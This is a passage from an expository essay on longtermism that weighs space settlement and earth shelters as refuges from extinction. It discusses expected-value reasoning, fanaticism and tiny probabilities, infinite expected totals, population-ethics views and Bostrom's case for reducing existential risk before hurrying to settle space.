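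Kelly and Zach Weinersmith raise similar doubts in *A City on Mars* (2023), and add that Martian soil contains toxic salts and that a race for territory in space could cause conflict on Earth. They recommend doing decades of research and then settling on a large scale. Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), argues that Earth would be a better place to live than Mars even after being struck by an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs.

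Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, objects to critics who ask which part of humanity a space refuge would save. He says nobody asks this about a lifeboat, and that the first question should be whether the refuge works. That is a fair reply to those critics, but the Weinersmiths and Becker doubt that a refuge would work, and his argument about language does not answer that doubt.

Present plans are far from producing an independent settlement. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but only with regular deliveries from Earth. The longest stay on another world is the three days that the last Apollo astronauts spent on the Moon in 1972. NASA and China both aim to land people there around the end of this decade. Elon Musk, who has long wanted a city on Mars as insurance against extinction, said in February 2026 that SpaceX would concentrate first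 on a city on the Moon.

According to Turyshev, realistic goals for the next 10 to 20 years include habitats that crews can repair, small plants for processing local materials and experiments with artificial gravity. Broad local industry would take several more decades, and Turyshev says nobody can yet put a date on full independence. If independence took 300 years and the risk stayed at 1 in 6 a century, humanity would have a 58 per cent chance of surviving that long.

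A settlement could provide some protection before then. If a plague killed everybody on Earth, colonists with a few years of supplies and a way home could return and repopulate it. One commenter on *Security Among The Stars*, an essay by Christopher Lankhof, thinks this might be possible by 2050 or 2060. That date is much more optimistic than anything in Turyshev's study, but the task is easier, because the colonists would need only to outlast the disaster and return to a habitable Earth.

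### Refuges on Earth

Shelters on Earth could provide much of the same protection as space settlements, and sooner. Another commenter on Lankhof's essay guesses that good shelters would provide most of it and be far cheaper and easier to build. A shelter needs food, filtered air and a sealed door, but not a rocket or a spinning habitat, and people could return to the surface after the disaster.

Suppose that, in the model, the local risk is 10 per cent a century and the shared risk is 1 per cent. A shelter that saves enough people to rebuild after nine out of ten local disasters reduces the local risk to 1 per cent and raises humanity's life expectancy from 9 centuries to 50. A second, fully independent settlement would have the same effect. Once the shelter existed, adding a second settlement with equally good protection would raise life expectancy to 99 centuries.

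Shelters have practical weaknesses too. A defender of space settlement replies that one careless resident could let a disease into a bunker without anyone noticing until it was too late. The defender argues that in space the surroundings keep people isolated, and a serious mistake kills people quickly enough for others to learn from it. Lankhof adds that settlement attracts money and enthusiasm that bunkers do not, and knows of no shelter built specifically to save humanity. Gottlieb, following Ord, expects that some of the money for settlement would come from people who would never have paid for other protection.

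Ćirković accepts that shelters, food stores and protected seed and DNA banks would help humanity last longer on Earth, but thinks many of these jobs could be done better in space. He warns that natural disasters would otherwise end humanity after a "minuscule fraction" of the Earth's remaining habitable time, though his own figures are less alarming. He estimates the chance of extinction by asteroid at about 1 in 100 million a year and the risk from the largest volcanic eruptions at about twice that, which together give a life expectancy of some 33 million years.

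That is about 3 per cent of the next billion years, and surviving for longer would require protection against several such disasters. Shelters might provide that protection while the Earth remained habitable, but they would do little against a hostile AI that controlled the surface. They also could not raise the Earth's carrying capacity or keep people alive indefinitely once the planet had become too hot.

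## Whether a huge expected total should guide choices

Someone can accept that settlement would multiply the expected total of human welfare by millions and still refuse to act on it, because the expected total is only a description of what might happen. Basing a decision on it requires a further rule, such as expected value theory, which holds that the better of two options is always the one with the higher probability-weighted total.

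The chance that a donation brings about a huge future is also much smaller than the chance of that future happening. In Tarsney's calculation, a one-in-a-million chance that people would both settle the stars and become very safe from extinction was enough to make the expected total enormous. But a $1 million donation raised the chance of survival by only 1 in 50 trillion. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10^19 that the donation brings about the large, safe future that justifies it.

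### How far a choice rests on tiny probabilities

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney suggests a way to measure this. List the possible results of each option from worst to best. Cut off the worst results up to some total probability μ, cut off the best results up to the same probability, and recalculate the expected values from what remains. If μ* is the smallest cut that changes which option comes out ahead, the score is

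1 − 2μ*

A score near 1 means the choice depends on outcomes that almost certainly won't happen. The table compares two gambles with saving one life for certain.

| Gamble | Expected lives saved | Cut needed at each end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of saving 10 people | 2 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 1 in a million chance of saving 2 million | 2 | 0.00005% | 0.999999 |

The measure is rough. Two options that are nearly tied also score close to 1, even if no long odds are involved.

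Tarsney thinks that most of the expected value of a typical longtermist project, including the part that puts it ahead of ordinary charity, could depend on a set of unlikely assumptions with joint odds of about 1 in 10^18 or less. A more hopeful person might put the project's effect on the chance of survival at 1 in 10 million and think settlement, fast ships, digital people and a very low extinction rate are each more likely than not. To exclude most of the project's value, one would then have to ignore probabilities as high as 1 in 100 million or more, at least ten billion times higher than Tarsney's figure. Both figures are illustrative, and reasonable people could hold either.

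### Whether to follow expected value at such odds

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would spend it on bednets and is certain to save a life. The other would research how to build computers out of positronium, a kind of matter that should be common in the far future, so that digital people might live on them for ever. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that, however small the chance of success, a large enough payoff would make the research the better choice.

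Most people would instinctively buy the bednets. Wilkinson distrusts that instinct because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

A series of attractive trades also leads to the fanatical view. A 99.9999 per cent chance of saving 10 billion people seems better than saving one person for certain. Each further trade gives up a millionth of the remaining chance, which seems worth it if the number saved rises enough. After about 41 million such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below 1 in 10^18. Anyone who refuses the last gamble has to refuse one of the trades that led to it. Wilkinson admits that some people will see little harm in that.

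The alternatives have more serious drawbacks. Many economists avoid fanaticism by capping how much any outcome can count. Suppose a history containing x units of welfare counts as x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1. The choice is between 10 extra units for certain and a 50% chance of 22.

- If the rest of history contains no welfare, the certain 10 units win, by 0.0909 to 0.0902.
- If the rest of history contains 1,000 units, the gamble wins, by 0.90998 to 0.90991.

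What we should do today would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, even though we cannot affect them. The ranking also flips if both stakes shrink to a tenth, since an even chance of 2.2 units is then better than one unit for certain. Wilkinson argues that every way of rejecting fanaticism has some version of the Egyptian problem.

Wilkinson reports an argument by the philosopher Bradley Monton that people live only once and make too few choices for their gains and losses to average out, as the usual case for following expected value assumes. Someone who gambled at odds of 1 in 10^18 every second for 80 years would have about a 1 in 400 million chance of ever winning. Monton thinks people may ignore outcomes that are improbable enough.

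Wilkinson replies that in ethics we should count everybody's decisions, and that if enough people take actions with a small chance of success, some will succeed. This works for a million research projects on different diseases, but less well for the long future, because there is only one future. A million donors could together raise humanity's chance of survival, but if nobody ever settles the stars, none of their donations will produce the welfare expected from space settlement.

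Ignoring small probabilities also needs a workable rule. Each exact way a car could crash is extremely unlikely, so ignoring them one at a time would mean ignoring crashes altogether. Tarsney's measure avoids this by cutting off the best and worst results according to their total probability. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind leads either to fanatical choices after all or to preferences that run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A.

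Even a workable rule for ignoring tiny probabilities might not let people disregard the far future. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in a Global Priorities Institute working paper that longtermism survives such a rule. She rejects, among others, the argument that extinction risks are low enough to ignore. They are clearly too high to ignore on Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk this century.

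Whether a chance is too small to count depends on whose probability has to pass the threshold. If people ignore anything less likely than 1 in a billion, a single donor would ignore their 1 in 50 trillion chance of bringing about the large, safe future. Tarsney thinks humanity as a whole could raise its chance of survival by at least a percentage point. That would give it a 1 in 100 million chance of bringing about that future, which it would have to take into account.

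Tarsney proposes a middle way, on which people must choose an option if it is at least as likely as its rival to reach any given level of total welfare, and more likely to reach some levels. A long shot normally fails this test against a sure thing. But nobody knows how much welfare the rest of the universe contains, and adding that huge uncertainty to both options can make the long shot pass. He thinks this probably obliges even people who dislike long shots to work on extinction risk whenever doing so has the higher expected value, though he considers the case borderline.

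### If the expected total were infinite

Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that a fanatic, someone who always follows expected value, must prefer any chance of infinite value to any certain finite good. Such a person would spend all their effort looking for tiny differences in the chance of infinite value.

In 1991, Ng found a related paradox that affects people who care only a little about the future. Suppose the present generation would give up one unit of its own welfare only in return for 1,000 units of future welfare. If the expected future holds 80 trillion units, an added one-in-a-million risk of extinction reduces that total by 80 million, which the present generation values at 80,000 of its own units. It would accept the risk for any gain to itself above that amount.

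If expected future welfare is infinite, any fraction of it is also infinite, so no finite gain could justify even a tiny risk of losing it. People who valued future welfare at a trillionth of their own would have to be as cautious as people who valued the two equally.

They might try to avoid this problem by deciding directly how much risk to accept, for example a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in return for some fixed gain. Ng replies that this conflicts with the rate of 1,000 to 1, and that both generations could do better if present people took less risk with extinction and made fewer ordinary sacrifices in return. He also doesn't think it reasonable to use the future only as a tie-breaker, because anyone who cares about it at all would give up something trivial for a large enough benefit to it.

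Ng argues that the expected total is finite because matter and the happiness one brain can feel are both limited. But his argument requires certainty about this, and Krauss and Starkman left open the possibility that people might one day move into new universes. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that happy people will exist for ever, the expected total is already infinite, and settling space cannot make it larger.

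Settlement might double the chance of an endless future, for example from one in a billion to two in a billion, but the expected total would be infinite either way. Reducing extinction risk would not raise an infinite expected total either, so Ng's extreme caution makes sense only for people who compare the chances of an endless future instead of the expected totals. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that otherwise many of the theories that support longtermism seem to imply that no available action is better than any other.

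Wilkinson (2026) shows in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the calculation can break down even if every possible future is finite. The paper models settlements that drift too far apart to affect one another. In the simplest case, each settlement is exactly as likely to found another as to die out. Starting from one settlement, the line is certain to end eventually, but the expected number of settlements stays at one for ever, so the expected number of years that people spend living in them is infinite. If average welfare might turn out to be either good or bad, the good futures contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity, so the expected total is undefined.

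A coin game that decision theorists use, called the Pasadena game, goes wrong in a similar way. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, you win 2^n/n when n is odd and lose the same amount when n is even. The expected winnings are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

which comes to 0.69 in that order. Taking two positive terms for each negative one gives 1.04, and other orders give any answer you like.

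If the future is like this, expected value theory cannot even rank saving a child's life above doing nothing. Wilkinson considers giving extreme totals less than their full weight, but shows that a stronger version of expected value theory can rank the options without doing so. Physics seems to rule out settlements that multiply for ever, but Wilkinson replies that nobody knows this for certain, and that the model does not need them to, because the chance of a line of settlements lasting for ever is zero. The model does need the total to be able to grow without limit before the line ends. Finite matter and energy probably set a limit, so the problem arises only from a remote possibility of the kind that Monton would ignore.

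### Other ways of counting

The reasons given so far for not acting on the expected total concern probability, but others concern what the total should include. In one possible future, a population of 10 billion lasts for 1 million years. In another, humans settle space, and the population is 1,000 times as large and lasts 1,000 times as long. Everyone in both futures has one unit of welfare a year.

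| What counts | Earth only | Settled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10^16 | 10^22 | 1 million times |
| Average welfare of everyone who ever lives | 1 | 1 | none |
| Average welfare at each date, added up over the years | 10^6 | 10^9 | 1,000 times |
| Welfare of people alive now, with 40 years left each | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^11 | none |
| Total, discounted at 1% a year, settled at once | 10^12 | 10^15 | 1,000 times |
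| Total, discounted at 1% a year, settled after 1,000 years | 10^12 | 1.05 × 10^12 | 4.5% |

On the average view, the result depends on whose welfare we average. If we include everyone who ever lives, adding people with the same welfare doesn't change the average. Even if the 100 billion people born so far had half as much welfare on average, settlement would raise the overall average by only 0.04 per cent. If settlers had 0.9 units each instead of 1, the total would rise 900,000-fold and the average would fall by a tenth. The Egyptian problem was originally an objection to this view, because whether an extra life raises the average depends on how well everyone else in history lived.

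Some people think it is good to make existing people happier but neither good nor bad to create new happy people. If only people alive now count, settlement adds nothing unless they live to enjoy it. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below 1 per cent, since we might learn to stop ageing. With a 1 per cent chance that the present population lives as long as humanity does, the expected welfare that counts is about 10^14 on Earth and 10^17 with settlement. Settlement then again multiplies the total by about 1,000, entirely because people already alive would live longer.

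Many who hold this view also think that creating a miserable person is bad. If so, settlement could do great harm. If one person in 1,000 had a welfare of −1 and happy people did not count, total welfare would be −10^19 with settlement and −10^13 if people stayed on Earth.

People might also value humanity's survival for reasons other than the number of lives. Some philosophers regard humanity as something valuable that we should conserve, like a great work of art (Mogensen 2023, *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*). On this view, settlement would matter only as far as it helped humanity to last, and filling the galaxy would add little.

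A constant yearly discount removes nearly all the value of extra time. At 1 per cent, a unit of welfare today counts as much as 22,000 units in 1,000 years, and over 99 per cent of the discounted total falls within the next 500 years. Extra people still count if they arrive soon. At 0.1 per cent, settling space after 1,000 years multiplies the total by nearly 370. Discounting keeps the total finite even if life never ends, but Tarsney and Wilkinson note that it leaves much less support for longtermism.

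Bostrom thinks his case for the value of colonisation could survive some discounting. His figure of 10^38 digital people supports this. They would outnumber 10 billion people by 10^28 to one, so at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, they would still double the discounted total if they all arrived within about 6,400 years.

Someone unsure which of these views is right might also average over them, weighting each by their credence in it. Tarsney points out that even a small credence in the total view could then determine the result. With a 1 per cent credence in the total view and 99 per cent in the average view, the settled future would still be about a million times better, provided a unit on one scale equals a unit on the other. Philosophers disagree about whether moral views can be compared in this way, and people who refuse to base their choices on a 1 in 10^18 chance may be equally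 wary of basing them on a view they think is false.

### Whether to hurry or be careful

People who accept the total view and follow expected value still have to decide whether to settle space quickly or first make sure that humanity survives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with the case for hurrying. He estimates that each second of delay in colonising the local supercluster loses about 10^29 potential digital lives, or more than 10 trillion biological ones.

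He then argues that safety matters far more, because stars last for billions of years and a delay uses up very little of that time. Suppose settled space would stay habitable for D years, and people have a chance S of getting there. The expected value is proportional to S × D. If a delay of d years raises the chance by Δ, the value is proportional to (S + Δ) × (D − d), and the two are equal when

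d = D × Δ/(S + Δ)

If D is 1 billion years, raising the chance from 99 to 100 per cent is worth a delay of 10 million years, and raising it from 50 to 51 per cent is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years. Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should make reducing existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four".

This calculation treats the years of waiting as safe. If humanity faces a constant extinction rate r, a delay of d years multiplies the value of everything after it by e^(−rd), whether the settled population stays level or grows with the cube of time. A delay that raises the chance from 99 to 100 per cent then breaks even at

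d = ln(1/0.99)/r ≈ 0.01/r

which is 1 per cent of humanity's life expectancy.

| Extinction rate | Life expectancy | Delay worth one percentage point of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion a year | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 1 in a million a year | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 0.01% a year | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 20% a century | 450 years | 4.5 years |

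Bostrom expects we could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. His advice still holds at Ng's rate of 0.01 per cent a year, because one percentage point of safety is then worth a century of delay. At 20 per cent a century, a ten-year delay that bought one point of safety would do more harm than good. However, a higher rate also means more danger to remove. A delay that raised the chance of reaching space from 80 to 90 per cent would be worthwhile if it lasted less than 53 years.

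The table lists the danger of waiting separately from the safety gained. If the percentage point is already net of that danger, Bostrom's argument works at any extinction rate, and the difficulty is finding a delay that makes people safer overall. This is hardest if settling space would itself lower the risk, because waiting would then prolong the most dangerous period.

A lasting cut in the extinction rate is worth more than a single gain in safety. If settlers spread out in all directions, the expected total varies as 1/r⁴, where r is the extinction rate, so lowering r from 0.01 to 0.0099 per cent a year would justify a delay of about 400 years.

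If only people alive now count, Bostrom finds no such simple rule. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people alive when he wrote, a disaster on the same scale as world poverty or disease. If they also have some chance of living to enjoy settled space, speed matters much more, because some of them would die of old age during a delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If nearly all the value for present people lay in surviving until space is settled, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about 16 months.
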